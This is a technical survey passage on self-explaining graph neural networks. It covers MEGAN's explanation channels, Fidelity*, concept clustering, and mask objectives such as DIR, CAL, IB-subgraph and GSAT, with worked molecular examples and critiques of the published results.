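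They also acknowledge that co-training reduces the task to counting subgraphs. Each highlighted atom adds at most 1 to the sum, so a molecule twice as far from the reference needs twice as much highlighting. This works if every hydroxyl group adds a similar amount to solubility, but less well if one atom has a very large effect or if a group matters only in combination with another. In *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, Teufel and Friederich (2024) state the underlying assumption that co-training will pick out a structure only if it correlates with the target across the dataset. A group that raises the value in half of its settings and lowers it equally in the other half has no such correlation.

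Molecules in which opposing evidence cancels are also a problem for co-training. If a large ring and several hydroxyl groups leave a molecule just above the reference, t is close to zero, and co-training pushes the scores in channel 2 down even though the hydroxyl groups matter. Two channels should be most useful for this kind of molecule. The prediction loss counteracts the push, since the network still has to use those groups to predict the value accurately. The conflict seems manageable at the low values of γ that Teufel and colleagues used, since their co-trained networks scored explanation AUCs above 0.9 for atoms on RbMotifs, a synthetic dataset with opposing motifs.

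### One channel per class

For classification, MEGAN has as many channels as there are classes, and each channel should highlight the evidence for its own class. Co-training treats every channel as a separate yes-or-no classifier. In kgcnn, the sum of its scores becomes a probability,

p(k) = sigmoid(s(k) − M)

and the loss is the binary cross-entropy, which is −log p(k) if the graph belongs to class k and −log(1 − p(k)) if it does not. (The published formula leaves out the sigmoid and the shift by M.) This version gives clearer guidance than the one for regression, because a channel's scores are also pushed down on every graph that belongs to another class.

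The value of M needs some care because the default in kgcnn is 10, so a channel reaches a probability of 0.5 only when its scores add up to 10. The scores of the six atoms in 2-nitropropane add up to at most 6, which gives a probability below 0.02 however strongly the mask highlights the nitro group. On a dataset of small molecules, the default would push scores towards 1 on every atom of every mutagen, and the sparsity term would have to counteract this.

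### Training on known explanations

If the correct explanation for each training graph is known, because the dataset is synthetic or people have annotated it, MEGAN can learn the masks directly. This is called explanation supervision. The software package of Teufel and colleagues returns the prediction, the node masks and the edge masks for each graph, and each output can have its own loss. The user switches off the two mask losses for ordinary training. With explanation supervision, these losses measure how far the masks are from the reference masks, and their gradients flow back through the sigmoids into the attention layers.

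Researchers had already trained image and text models on reference explanations. In some of that work, training an image classifier on maps of where people look improved both its accuracy and its explanations. For MEGAN, the reference masks also determine what each channel represents. Teufel and colleagues put the motifs that lower the value in the first reference mask and those that raise it in the second, and they needed no co-training. The supervised masks matched the known motifs almost perfectly on RbMotifs.

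Supervising the masks rewards plausibility directly. A network can learn to produce the expected mask while still using much information from other parts of the graph, so a separate test is needed to check whether it relies on the highlighted parts.

### Fidelity*: switching off one channel

Teufel and colleagues designed such a test, called Fidelity*, around the meanings of the channels. It sets one channel's node mask to zero at the readout, leaves everything else unchanged and records how far the prediction moves. If ŷ(k) is the prediction without channel k, the size of the change is Δ(k) = |ŷ − ŷ(k)|. The measure averages these changes over the channels, each with a sign:

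Fidelity* = (1/K) Σ ±Δ(k)

The sign is positive if the prediction moved in the direction the channel's meaning implies, and negative if it moved the other way. Removing evidence for low solubility should raise the prediction, and removing evidence for high solubility should lower it. In classification, removing the evidence for a class should lower the network's confidence in that class.

For propanol, switching off channel 1 raises the prediction from 0.45 to 2.55, and switching off channel 2 lowers it to −5.10. Both changes are in the expected direction, so Fidelity* is (2.10 + 5.55)/2, or about 3.8. If the channels had swapped roles, the changes would be equally large but in the wrong directions, and the score would be −3.8. Fidelity* revealed this problem on RbMotifs. Over 50 training runs, the middle half of the scores ranged from −5.1 to 10.6 without co-training and from 1.9 to 3.3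 with γ = 0.1.

Fidelity* doesn't change the input features, so it avoids the ambiguity of setting them to 0. But the score is in the units of the target, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. Teufel and colleagues report medians of 7.15 for solubility and 0.67 for the energy gap of light-emitting molecules, and they attribute the difference mainly to the much narrower range of the energy gap. Because Fidelity* is an average over channels, it can also be positive when one channel moves the prediction in the wrong direction. For example, if one channel moves it by 6 in the right direction and another moves it by 2 in the wrong one, Fidelity* is still 2. Reporting each channel separately would avoid this.

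### Film reviews

Teufel and colleagues also tried MEGAN on 2,000 IMDB film reviews, each either positive or negative. Each word became a node with a 50-number vector from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, and edges linked it to the two words before it and the two after it. The network had one channel for each sentiment.

The median F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) over 50 runs was 0.86. An ordinary graph network had scored 0.85 on the same task, and a system built on the language model BERT had scored 0.97. Only about 1% of the words had mask values above 0.5. In the published examples, phrases with positive or negative adjectives mostly appear in the matching channel. The negative channel was empty for a wholly positive review of a Frank Zappa concert film.

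MEGAN makes two mistakes in a hostile review of the film *Burnt Money*. It puts the phrase "never a bad thing" in the negative channel, and it puts the opening sentence, which sarcastically calls the film "the perfect festival film", in the positive one. In another review, it wrongly puts the neutral plot summary at the start in the negative channel, probably because of the word "criminals".

All three errors are what one would expect from a network that counts positive-sounding and negative-sounding words. The graph did not prevent the network from handling negation, because "never" and "bad" are two positions apart and so share an edge. Co-training may have encouraged the counting, but a small training set and short word vectors could also explain it. The masks may be faithful to the network even though they are wrong as readings of the text. If the network did treat "never a bad thing"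 as criticism, highlighting the phrase in the negative channel reveals a weakness that the F1 score does not.

### Light-emitting molecules

In chemistry, Teufel and colleagues chose a property that people have less intuition about, the singlet–triplet gap, which is the energy difference between two kinds of excited state. An organic molecule needs a small gap to emit light through thermally activated delayed fluorescence, and molecules that do so are candidates for cheaper OLED displays. The dataset has about 500,000 molecules with gaps from quantum-chemical simulations. Over three training runs, MEGAN predicted the gap with a median R² of 0.90 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain).

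The team then examined the test molecules' masks and noted which groups kept appearing in each channel. They compared these groups with established chemistry and with hypotheses that an earlier study had drawn from decision trees.

| Group | Effect on the gap, according to the masks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Triarylamine bridges | Lowers it | Established |
| Carbonyl groups | Lowers it | Earlier hypothesis |
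| Conjugated bridges | Raises it | Earlier hypothesis |
| Thiophene and thiazole rings | Raises it | Earlier hypothesis |
| Cyano groups | Lowers it | New hypothesis |
| Silane groups | Raises it | New hypothesis |
| Phosphine oxides | Raises it | New hypothesis |
| Benzotriazole derivatives | Raises it | New hypothesis |
| Triazole bridges | Raises it | New hypothesis |

Chemists can explain the first row. A triarylamine is a nitrogen bonded to three aromatic rings. When it bridges two halves of a molecule, it twists them out of line. This separates the electron-donating part from the electron-accepting part, which reduces the gap. A single-channel mask could have highlighted all nine groups but could not have provided the information in the middle column.

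The evidence for the new hypotheses is much weaker than the evidence for the first row. People selected the examples by eye, and a group can appear in a channel because it often occurs alongside the real cause. One could test a hypothesis by adding or removing a group, such as cyano, in many molecules and simulating the gap again.

### Drug molecules that clump together

MEGAN's most extensive application so far is in drug discovery. In *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery with Predictive Insights from Explainable AI*, Sturm, Teufel and colleagues (2023) trained it to recognise small molecules that clump together in solution. These clumps can disrupt proteins indiscriminately, making a molecule look like a promising drug in a screening test when it isn't. The training data contained 12,338 molecules that clump and 177,048 that don't, and the network had one channel for each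 class.

MEGAN was 82% accurate on a balanced test set, compared with 73% for a reimplementation of an earlier model based on molecular descriptors. Its accuracy fell to 67% on 58 drugs from two other studies, where it recognised 24 of the 28 non-aggregators but only 15 of the 30 aggregators.

Some of the masks make chemical sense. The team applied the network to 12 small relatives of pyridine, a ring of five carbons and a nitrogen, and calculated how strongly two copies of each molecule attract each other. The four predicted aggregators attracted each other more strongly than the eight predicted non-aggregators. In all four, the aggregator channel highlighted a hydroxyl group next to the ring's nitrogen, where the two copies form a pair of hydrogen bonds. When the hydroxyl group was elsewhere on the ring, the non-aggregator channel highlighted it instead. None of the 12 molecules had a measured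 aggregation label, so this comparison supports a plausible mechanism but doesn't test the masks against observed aggregation.

Another case shows the weakness of masks that act at the readout. Two compounds from the training data differ only by a methyl group, but one aggregates and the other does not. MEGAN classifies both correctly, so the methyl group must be responsible for the difference between the predictions. But the mask gives it little importance and instead highlights different parts of the ring system that the two molecules share. Sturm and colleagues take this as a sign that the network discriminates between parts of the ring system. A simpler reading is that message passing carried information about the methyl group into the ring atoms, and the mask then marked those atoms as important. The case conflicts with the paper's statement that only information from nodes with high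 attention values reaches the prediction.

The study's laboratory test started from clioquinol, a known aggregator. A program made small changes to the molecule and kept the variants whose predictions differed most from the original's. One variant was methylclioquinol, in which a methyl group replaces the hydrogen on the oxygen. MEGAN predicted that it would not aggregate. The team made the compound, measured particle sizes at concentrations up to 100 micromolar, and found that it did not. This is good evidence for the classifier, though from a single molecule. It is little evidence about the masks, because the search ranked candidates only by their predictions.

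### Concepts from clustered masks

A mask explains only one prediction, so finding a general pattern means comparing thousands of masks. Teufel and Friederich automated the comparison. Each readout g(k) depends mostly on the nodes that channel k highlights, so graphs with similar highlighted parts should have similar readouts, even if the graphs differ elsewhere. Their extended network, MEGAN2, uses an extra network to convert each readout to a unit vector. An additional training loss pulls this vector towards a second version of itself, computed from a thresholded and slightly noisy mask, and pushes it away from the vectors of other graphs.

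A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of vectors in each channel, without a preset number of groups. Each group is a concept, a kind of substructure that the network highlights repeatedly. The concept's typical effect is the average change in the prediction when the channel is switched off for each member. Finally, a search deletes nodes and edges from member graphs to find a small prototype that still resembles the group.

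On about 6,500 molecules with mutagenicity labels, MEGAN recovered the nitro group and fused aromatic rings, which earlier explainers had also found. It added aromatic amines, azides and epoxides as signs of a mutagen. For the other class, it found trifluoromethyl and sulfonic acid groups, which chemists had described as detoxifying. The separate channel for "not mutagenic" let the network mark these groups as evidence against mutagenicity.

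The clusters also have faults. Haloalkenes appeared as evidence for both classes, and Teufel and Friederich suspect that this happened because co-training assumes evidence is additive. The method also tends to split one motif into several concepts. On BA-2Motifs, which has two motifs, it returned 14 clusters that differed only in how the motif was attached to the rest of the graph. The extra training loss may contribute to this, since it pushes apart any two graphs in a batch, including those with the same motif. Message passing also contributes, because a highlighted atom's vector also describes its surroundings. This splitting can be useful for molecules. In the solubility data, amines on carbon chains and amines on aromatic rings formed separate concepts, and chemists would also treat them differently.

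Sturm and colleagues found 159 concepts in their aggregation network, 134 of them in the aggregator channel. In the most surprising one, ureas appeared as evidence for aggregation, while thioureas, which have a sulfur in place of the oxygen, appeared as evidence against it unless they were next to an electron-withdrawing group such as a carbonyl. The raw data lean slightly the other way, with thioureas in 2.7% of the aggregators and 2.4% of the non-aggregators. The network may have found a real effect of context that doesn't show in the totals, or the concept may be an artefact. Counting thioureas with and without a neighbouring electron-withdrawing group would help to determine which.

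*Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) uses MEGAN's concepts to steer a model that generates new graphs. It describes each graph by its distance to every concept, from 0 for a core member to 1 for a graph outside the concept, and guides the model with these distances.

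## Training objectives that make a mask selective

If training rewards only correct predictions, a network has no reason to leave anything out of its mask. An extractor that scores every edge 1 passes on the original graph, so g(e(G)) becomes an ordinary graph network and can be just as accurate. Its mask tells the reader nothing. The sigmoid scorer of Tai and colleagues, with its average score of 0.89 on mutagenicity data, came close to this. Many self-explaining networks therefore add a second term to the loss,

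L = L_pred + β R

where R grows as the mask lets more of the graph through, and β is its weight. Others fix the size of the mask in advance or change what the predictor sees during training.

### Size penalties

The simplest choice for R is the size of the mask. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, used it in a network called SMGNN:

L = L_pred + β · (sum of the scores) / (number of edges)

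The earlier mask for 2-nitropropane, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, has a penalty of 0.5β, and a mask of all ones has a penalty of β. Raising any one of the five scores by 0.1 adds 0.02β, whatever its starting value. An edge keeps a high score only if that lowers the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds, and the score of an edge that doesn't help falls towards 0. MEGAN's sparsity term penalizes node scores in the same way.

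An older network, GISST, adds a term that should move each score towards 0 or 1. It uses the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. (The formula printed by Azzolin and colleagues has the opposite sign, which would reward scores near 0.5.)

The weight β is hard to choose. When Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, accuracy stayed between about 95% and 97% under weak penalties, then fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. The loss itself doesn't require this drop. With two equally common classes, a model that guesses from an empty mask has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the motif contains a quarter of the edges, a model that highlights only the motif and predicts perfectly has a loss of only 0.25 at β = 1. A more likely cause is that the penalty acts from the first training step and shrinks the scores before the extractor has learned which edges to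 keep.

Even when training works well, a size penalty can make the mask leave out relevant evidence. Azzolin and colleagues analysed an ideal case in which the network is perfectly accurate and every score is exactly 0 or 1. They proved that the loss is lowest when the mask highlights a smallest subgraph that still leads to the same label. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either alone would make it a mutagen, the lowest-loss mask highlights only one, though a chemist would want to see both.

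### Keeping a fixed share of the edges

DIR, which Wu and colleagues proposed along with the Spurious-Motif dataset, needs no size penalty because it keeps only the highest-scoring edges, up to a share that the designer sets. The share was 25% on Spurious-Motif, 60% on Graph-SST2 (sentences labelled by sentiment), and 80% on both MNIST-75sp and MolHIV, a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. A mask that keeps 80% of a molecule's edges doesn't much narrow down which part matters to the prediction. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest adequate subgraph, but finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

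Keeping a fixed 25% of edges suits Spurious-Motif badly. Its training graphs have 35 edges on average and its test graphs have 131, because the test set includes much larger bases. The mask therefore keeps about 9 edges in a typical training graph and 33 in a typical test graph. The motifs are no bigger in the test set, so most of those 33 edges must come from the base.

### Swapping the rest of the graph

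A size limit also doesn't determine which edges to keep. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, a mask on the base works almost as well in training as one on the motif. DIR addresses this by pairing each selected part with remainders from other graphs. If the label depends only on the selected part, changing the remainder shouldn't matter. Training works as follows:

1. Score each edge and split the graph into a selected part and a remainder.
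2. Classify the two parts separately. The remainder's classifier learns to predict the label from the remainder alone, so it picks up the shortcut. This loss updates only that classifier.
3. Pair the selected part with remainders from other graphs. For each pair, multiply the selected part's raw outputs by the sigmoid of the remainder's raw outputs.
4. Minimise the average loss over the pairs plus λ times its variance.

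Once trained, DIR predicts from the selected part alone.

Suppose the raw outputs for a selected house are 2, 1 and 0 for the classes house, cycle and crane, which on their own give the house class a probability of 0.67. Pairing the house with a base that usually accompanies houses, with outputs of perhaps 2, −2 and −2, raises that probability to 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. If the base instead usually accompanies cycles and has outputs of −2, 2 and −2, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Pairs that contradict the shortcut therefore influence training more.

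In this example the variance of the two losses is 0.25, so at λ = 0.01, the setting for Spurious-Motif, the variance term adds almost nothing to the loss. It still seems to help, because accuracy without it fell from 45.5% to 43.8% at b = 0.5 and from 39.9% to 37.1% at b = 0.9.

The method assumes that the relevant part of a graph can be separated from the rest. Wu and colleagues describe a case where it can't, in which several house motifs form a ring. The houses determine the label, while the ring shape only correlates with it. Cutting the ring to remove this shortcut also removes some of the evidence for the label.

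Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, swap remainders without fixing a size. Their method, causal attention learning (CAL), computes soft masks for nodes and edges. Each node or edge with a score of p in the mask has a score of 1 − p in a second mask, which defines the remainder. The loss has three terms:

L = L_sup + λ₁ L_unif + λ₂ L_caus

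L_sup is the prediction loss on the masked graph. L_unif measures how far the prediction on the remainder is from giving every class equal probability. L_caus adds the masked graph's vector to the vector of a different, randomly chosen graph's remainder and measures how well a classifier predicts the first graph's label from the sum.

None of the three terms rules out a mask of all ones. The remainder would then have no content, so its prediction could easily be uniform, and adding its vector to another graph's would change nothing important. Sui and colleagues argue that training won't produce such a mask because the relevant part shares more information with the label than the whole graph does, but this is impossible because a part computed from a graph contains no information that the graph lacks. A smaller part may still be easier to learn from, which could explain why their published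 masks concentrate on the motifs.

In the most biased of CAL's synthetic training sets, 90% of the houses had a tree as their base, while the test set had no such bias. CAL raised accuracy from 89.6% to 95.3% for GIN, a standard graph network that sums the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Without bias in training, GIN's accuracy barely changed (96.7% without CAL and 96.9% with it), so the gain at high bias probably came from relying less on the tree. The evidence for this is weaker for a graph convolutional network, whose accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the bias but also by 4.2 points without it.

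### Limiting information instead of size

Mutual information offers a different kind of limit. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is 0 if the two are independent, and knowing the result of a fair coin toss is worth log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The information bottleneck is a general principle for compressing data while keeping what predicts a label. For a masked graph G_S, an input graph G and a label Y, it becomes

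maximise I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second charges for information about the input.

*Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used this objective to select subgraphs, in a method called IB-subgraph. The ordinary prediction loss handles the first term. The second term, I(G_S; G), is difficult to estimate because the probability distribution over subgraphs is unknown. The method therefore trains an extra network T to distinguish matching pairs of graph and subgraph from mismatched ones. The estimate is the mean of T over matching pairs, minus the log of the mean of exp(T) over mismatched pairs. It is good only if T is up to date, so T needs its own training loop before every update of the main network.

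Poor starting weights can also lead the method to select every node or give every node about the same score. A connectivity loss counteracts this. It measures the share of the selected nodes' links that stay within the selection and the share of the other nodes' links that stay outside it, and penalises any shortfall from 100%. If the nitro group is selected in 2-nitropropane, four of the five bond ends on its atoms belong to bonds within the group. The carbons have the same ratio, so the loss is 0.4. Selecting all six atoms, or half-selecting each of them, gives a loss of 1. The drawback is that the loss favours compact selections, even if a molecule's relevant groups are far apart.

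The inner loop makes IB-subgraph very slow to train. Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours to train it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on MolHIV, compared with about 15 minutes for their own network, GSAT.

### GSAT's two bounds

GSAT (graph stochastic attention) starts from the same objective, but its masked graph is random because each training step keeps an edge with probability p. GSAT replaces both information terms with bounds that are easy to compute.

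I(G_S; Y) ≥ E[log P_θ(Y | G_S)] + H(Y)

E denotes an average. I(G_S; Y) depends on the true probability of each label given the masked graph. That probability is unknown, so GSAT uses the predictor's probability P_θ instead. A wrong probability can only lower the average, so the right-hand side never exceeds the true information. Because H(Y), the uncertainty in the labels, is constant, raising this bound amounts to minimising cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

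I(G_S; G) ≤ E[KL(P_φ(G_S | G) ‖ Q(G_S))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they differ more. P_φ is the distribution of masked graphs that the extractor produces for one input. The exact formula would compare P_φ with the distribution of masked graphs over all inputs, which is too hard to compute, so GSAT uses a fixed distribution Q instead. Any Q gives an upper bound on the exact value, and the bound is tighter when Q is closer to the true distribution.

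Miao and colleagues chose a Q that includes every edge with the same probability r. Both distributions treat edges as independent coin tosses, so the divergence is a sum over edges, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The full loss is

L = cross-entropy + β Σ [p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The coefficient β equals 1 divided by the number of edges, which turns the sum into an average. The value of r starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches 0.7, or 0.5 on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG.

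### The cost of one edge

At r = 0.7, an edge with p = 0.9 costs 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110, or about 0.12.

| Probability of keeping the edge | Cost at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.36 |

The penalty for dropping an edge with certainty is more than three times the penalty for keeping it with certainty, whereas a size penalty is zero for a dropped edge. Counting each bond once, and before multiplying by β, the earlier mask for 2-nitropropane has a penalty of 0.12 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.27. A mask with 1 on both bonds of the nitro group and 0.7 on the other three has a penalty of only 0.71. A size penalty would instead be lower for the earlier mask, because its average score is 0.5, compared with 0.82 for the second mask.

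### Reading the mask as reduced randomness

The KL term is lowest when p = 0.7 for every edge, and only the prediction loss can move an edge away from that value. Suppose half the molecules in a dataset are mutagens, and only the mutagens contain a nitro group. With p = 0.7 on both of its bonds, the group survives intact in 49% of draws. If the predictor can't recognise a damaged group, its average cross-entropy is at best about 0.48. Raising both probabilities to 1 lowers this to 0. For a mutagen with five bonds, the KL term rises by only 0.71/5, or 0.14, so training removes the randomness from the nitro group. Removing it from a carbon–carbon bond would raise the KL term without lowering the prediction loss.

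A GSAT score near 1 therefore marks an edge whose random removal would hurt the prediction. A score of 0.7 looks fairly important, but it means training left the edge at its default. A threshold of 0.5 could therefore highlight the whole molecule. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the edges. In their pictures, they rescale each graph's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This makes the ranking easy to see, but a graph with scores between 0.69 and 0.71 would look as selective as one with scores between 0.1 and 1.

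Miao and colleagues stress that GSAT makes no assumption about the size of the relevant subgraph or whether it is connected, but the claim about size is only partly true. Azzolin and colleagues considered the ideal case in which every edge has a score of either 1 or r. Edges at r add nothing to the KL term, and each highlighted edge adds log(1/r), which is 0.36 at r = 0.7. The KL term then penalizes the size of the highlighted part, so the smallest sufficient subgraph is again the best. GSAT still differs from a size penalty in that it leaves the other edges at r instead of pushing them towards 0, so its predictor still receives most of them.

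### A theorem about spurious correlations

Miao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect good masks. Suppose each graph contains a subgraph G* that determines its label through

Y = f(G*) + ε

where f is invertible and the noise ε is independent of the graph. Their theorem states that for any β from 0 to 1, choosing G_S = G* maximises I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G). A base that merely correlates with the label should then drop out of the mask.

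The proof rewrites the objective as

(1 − β) I(G; Y) − (1 − β) I(G; Y | G_S) − β I(G; G_S | Y)

The first term does not depend on the mask. The second subtracts the label information that the masked graph lacks, and the third subtracts the information it contains about the input beyond the label. Neither subtracted quantity can be negative, so a mask that makes both 0 is optimal. The second term is 0 for G* because the rest of the graph adds nothing about the label. The third is 0 only if the label also determines G*, which is why the theorem requires f to be invertible.

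That premise holds for Spurious-Motif, where each class has one motif, but fails when several motifs share a label. Suppose a quarter of the molecules in a toy dataset have an NO₂ group, a quarter have an NH₂ group and the rest have no nitrogen, and that molecules with either group are mutagens. Highlighting the whole group reveals which of the two is present, so I(G_S; G) is 1.04 nats. Highlighting only the nitrogen predicts the label equally well and lowers I(G_S; G) to 0.69 nats. For any β above 0, the lone nitrogen therefore scores better on the objective than the group that a chemist would call the explanation. The premise also fails on MNIST-75sp, since people write the same digit in different shapes and the label "3" doesn't determine which patches contain ink.

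The proof also has a gap when the labels are noisy. Its last step assumes that noise independent of the graph can still be ignored once the label is known, but a noisy label no longer determines G*. If two motifs are equally common and a random 10% of labels are wrong, the motif provides 0.37 nats of information about the label and 0.69 about the graph, so the objective equals 0.37 − 0.69β. This is negative for β above about 0.53, so an empty mask, which scores 0, does better. The theorem is safe only when labels are noise-free and each has one fixed motif. Even then, it applies to the exact objective, whereas GSAT minimises a bound on it.

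### Removing parts of GSAT

In 2022, Miao and colleagues tested what the randomness and the KL term contribute by training versions without them on Spurious-Motif, with GIN as the underlying network.

| Version | Explanation AUC, b = 0.5 | Explanation AUC, b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | Accuracy, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 0.80 | 0.72 | 51.9% | 44.2% |
| Randomness, no KL term | 0.66 | 0.66 | 46.0% | 49.8% |
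| KL term, no randomness | 0.60 | 0.55 | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Neither | 0.63 | 0.66 | 43.4% | 42.3% |

The full version produces the best masks at both levels of bias. Keeping the KL term without random sampling gives worse masks than removing both. This fits the theory, because the KL term limits information only if the network drops edges at random. Without sampling, later layers can scale the weakened messages back up. The KL term then mostly pulls the scores together, which makes their ranking less reliable.

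GSAT was less accurate with the KL term than without it at b = 0.9, and slightly less accurate at b = 0.7. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 10 points in accuracy and 0.12 in explanation AUC.

The benefit also depends on the underlying network. PNA is a more expressive graph network that combines several summaries of each node's neighbours, such as their mean and maximum. With PNA at b = 0.5, the explanation AUC was 0.83 for full GSAT and 0.79 with neither component. The gap was wider at b = 0.9 (0.89 and 0.80).

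Miao and colleagues also tried replacing the KL term with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the scores. They tested penalty weights from 0.00001 to 1, and the KL term did better. It usually worked best with r between 0.5 and 0.9. Values of r near 0, which favour sparse masks, often gave worse or less stable results. The comparison was made within GSAT, where sampling gives the KL term a clear meaning, so it doesn't show that size penalties are worse in networks without sampling.

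### Do masks cost accuracy?

On ordinary test data, a mask seems to lower accuracy by at most a few points. In 2022, Miao and colleagues compared three self-explaining networks with plain GIN. MolHIV results are classification AUCs multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct labels.

| Dataset | GIN | GSAT | DIR | IB-subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp | 95.74 | 96.24 | 88.51 | 93.10 |
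| MolHIV | 76.69 | 76.47 | 76.34 | 76.43 |
| Graph-SST2 | 82.73 | 82.95 | 82.32 | 82.99 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 39.87 | 52.74 | 45.49 | 54.36 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 38.57 | 44.22 | 37.61 | 46.19 |

(The paper reports 52.74% for GSAT at b = 0.5, but 51.9% in its ablation table.) On MolHIV and Graph-SST2, all differences from GIN are smaller than the variation between runs. DIR loses 7 points on MNIST-75sp. IB-subgraph is more accurate than GSAT on both versions of Spurious-Motif, but its explanation AUC is far lower, so accuracy is a poor guide to mask quality.

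GSAT's most striking result, a gain of almost 13 points at b = 0.5, doesn't show that it removes spurious correlations. Its accuracy of 52.74% is still poor, since guessing among three classes gives 33% and the motif alone determines the label. Much of the difficulty probably comes from the larger test graphs, because an ordinary network that Wu and colleagues trained on a version with no spurious correlation reached only 43%. GSAT's accuracy with GIN also falls as b rises, which shouldn't happen if the base no longer matters. With PNA, GSAT scored 57.0% at b = 0.9, below the 61.4% of PNA alone. But with the network that Wu and colleagues used, GSAT stayed between 53% and 57% at all three levels of bias.

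The choice of validation data probably also helps. Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training on Spurious-Motif by checking accuracy on graphs without the spurious correlation, and Miao and colleagues used the same data splits. Someone with a biased real dataset would rarely have unbiased data to check against.

Papers that introduce a method tend to report gains on real data too. Yu and colleagues found that IB-subgraph improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by 0.5 to 7.4 points. Sui and colleagues found improvements in all 24 of their comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Many of these gains are smaller than the standard deviations.

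Later reruns gave less favourable results. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues trained GIN and three mask-producing networks on five real datasets, and each result varied by 1 to 3 points between runs.

| Dataset | Measure | GIN | GISST | GSAT | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | F1 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| MUTAG | Accuracy | 81 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| BBBP (molecules) | AUC | 68 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
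| Graph-SST2 | Accuracy | 88 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| MNIST-75sp | Accuracy | 92 | 91 | 94 | 92 |

All three networks scored 2 or 3 points below GIN on MUTAG, BBBP and Graph-SST2. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but together they suggest a small but real drop in performance. GSAT again showed a gain on MNIST-75sp, this time of 2 points.

The same experiments included synthetic test sets that differ from the training data. In one task, a graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. GIN scored 61% on both shifted test sets, while GSAT scored 81% and 87%. SMGNN, with its size penalty, scored 55% and 75%. On a task similar to Spurious-Motif, GSAT scored higher than GIN on one shifted test set (67% to 63%) but lower on the other (57% to 64%).

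## Soft masks and sampled subgraphs

During training, GSAT gives an edge with a score of 0.7 a 70% chance of being kept, but when it predicts, it uses 0.7 as the edge's weight. In 2024, Chen and colleagues showed that these two uses of the score generally lead to different predictions, and argued that the mismatch makes masks worse.

If the scores are probabilities, the natural prediction is an average over all the subgraphs that random sampling could produce. Chen and colleagues call this average the subgraph multilinear extension:

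F(p) = Σ f(S) · Π p(e) · Π (1 − p(e))

The sum covers every subset S of the graph's edges, and f(S) is the predictor's output when only those edges are present. The first product covers the edges in S and the second covers the edges left out, so their product is the probability of drawing S. The five bonds of 2-nitropropane allow 32 subgraphs, and the roughly 25 edges of a typical BA-2Motifs graph allow about 34 million. Most networks avoid this sum by running the predictor once, on a graph weighted by the scores.

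### One edge crossed twice

The smallest example has two nodes, A and B, joined by an undirected edge with a score of 0.5. A starts with the value 1 and B with 0. In each round, every node replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values, each multiplied by the weight of the connecting edge. After two rounds, A's starting value has passed to B and back, multiplied by the edge weight each time.

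| Graph | Probability | A after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Edge kept | 0.5 | 1 |
| Edge dropped | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average over the two | | 0.5 |
| Weighted graph | | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

For a score of p, the weighted graph gives p² and the average gives p. The gap, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. At GSAT's usual default of p = 0.7, the two values are 0.49 and 0.7.

A message that crosses two different edges causes no such problem. In 2-nitropropane, for example, the single-bonded oxygen's message reaches the central carbon at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of its strength under the soft mask. Both bonds it crosses are kept in 35% of sampled subgraphs, so the average is the same. In a linear network, only messages that reuse an edge create a gap between the soft-mask output and the sampled average. Chen and colleagues miss this distinction in their proof because they raise each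 entry of the adjacency matrix to the power k, as if every message crossed one edge k times. Their conclusion still generally holds for undirected graphs, where a message can always go back across the edge it just crossed.

Nonlinear functions in the predictor are a second source of error. Suppose the output is max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are the weights of the two bonds in a nitro group, so that a hard mask gives 1 only if both bonds are present. If both bonds have scores of 0.7, the weighted graph gives 0.4, while the average over samples is 0.49. Chen and colleagues measured this gap on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG for GSAT with one to five layers, using both GIN and a linear network, and found that it grew with depth.

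### How the gap can mislead the extractor

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, so an error in the prediction also causes an error in the extractor's training signal. If the 0.25 and 0.5 above were predicted probabilities of the correct label, the cross-entropy would be 1.39 for the weighted graph and 0.69 for the average.

The gradient also differs. In the two-node example, the weighted output p² has a gradient of 2p with respect to the score p, while the average has a constant gradient of 1. The weighted graph's gradient is therefore 1.8 times the average's at a score of 0.9 but only a fifth of it at 0.1, so an important edge that starts with a low score may keep a low score.

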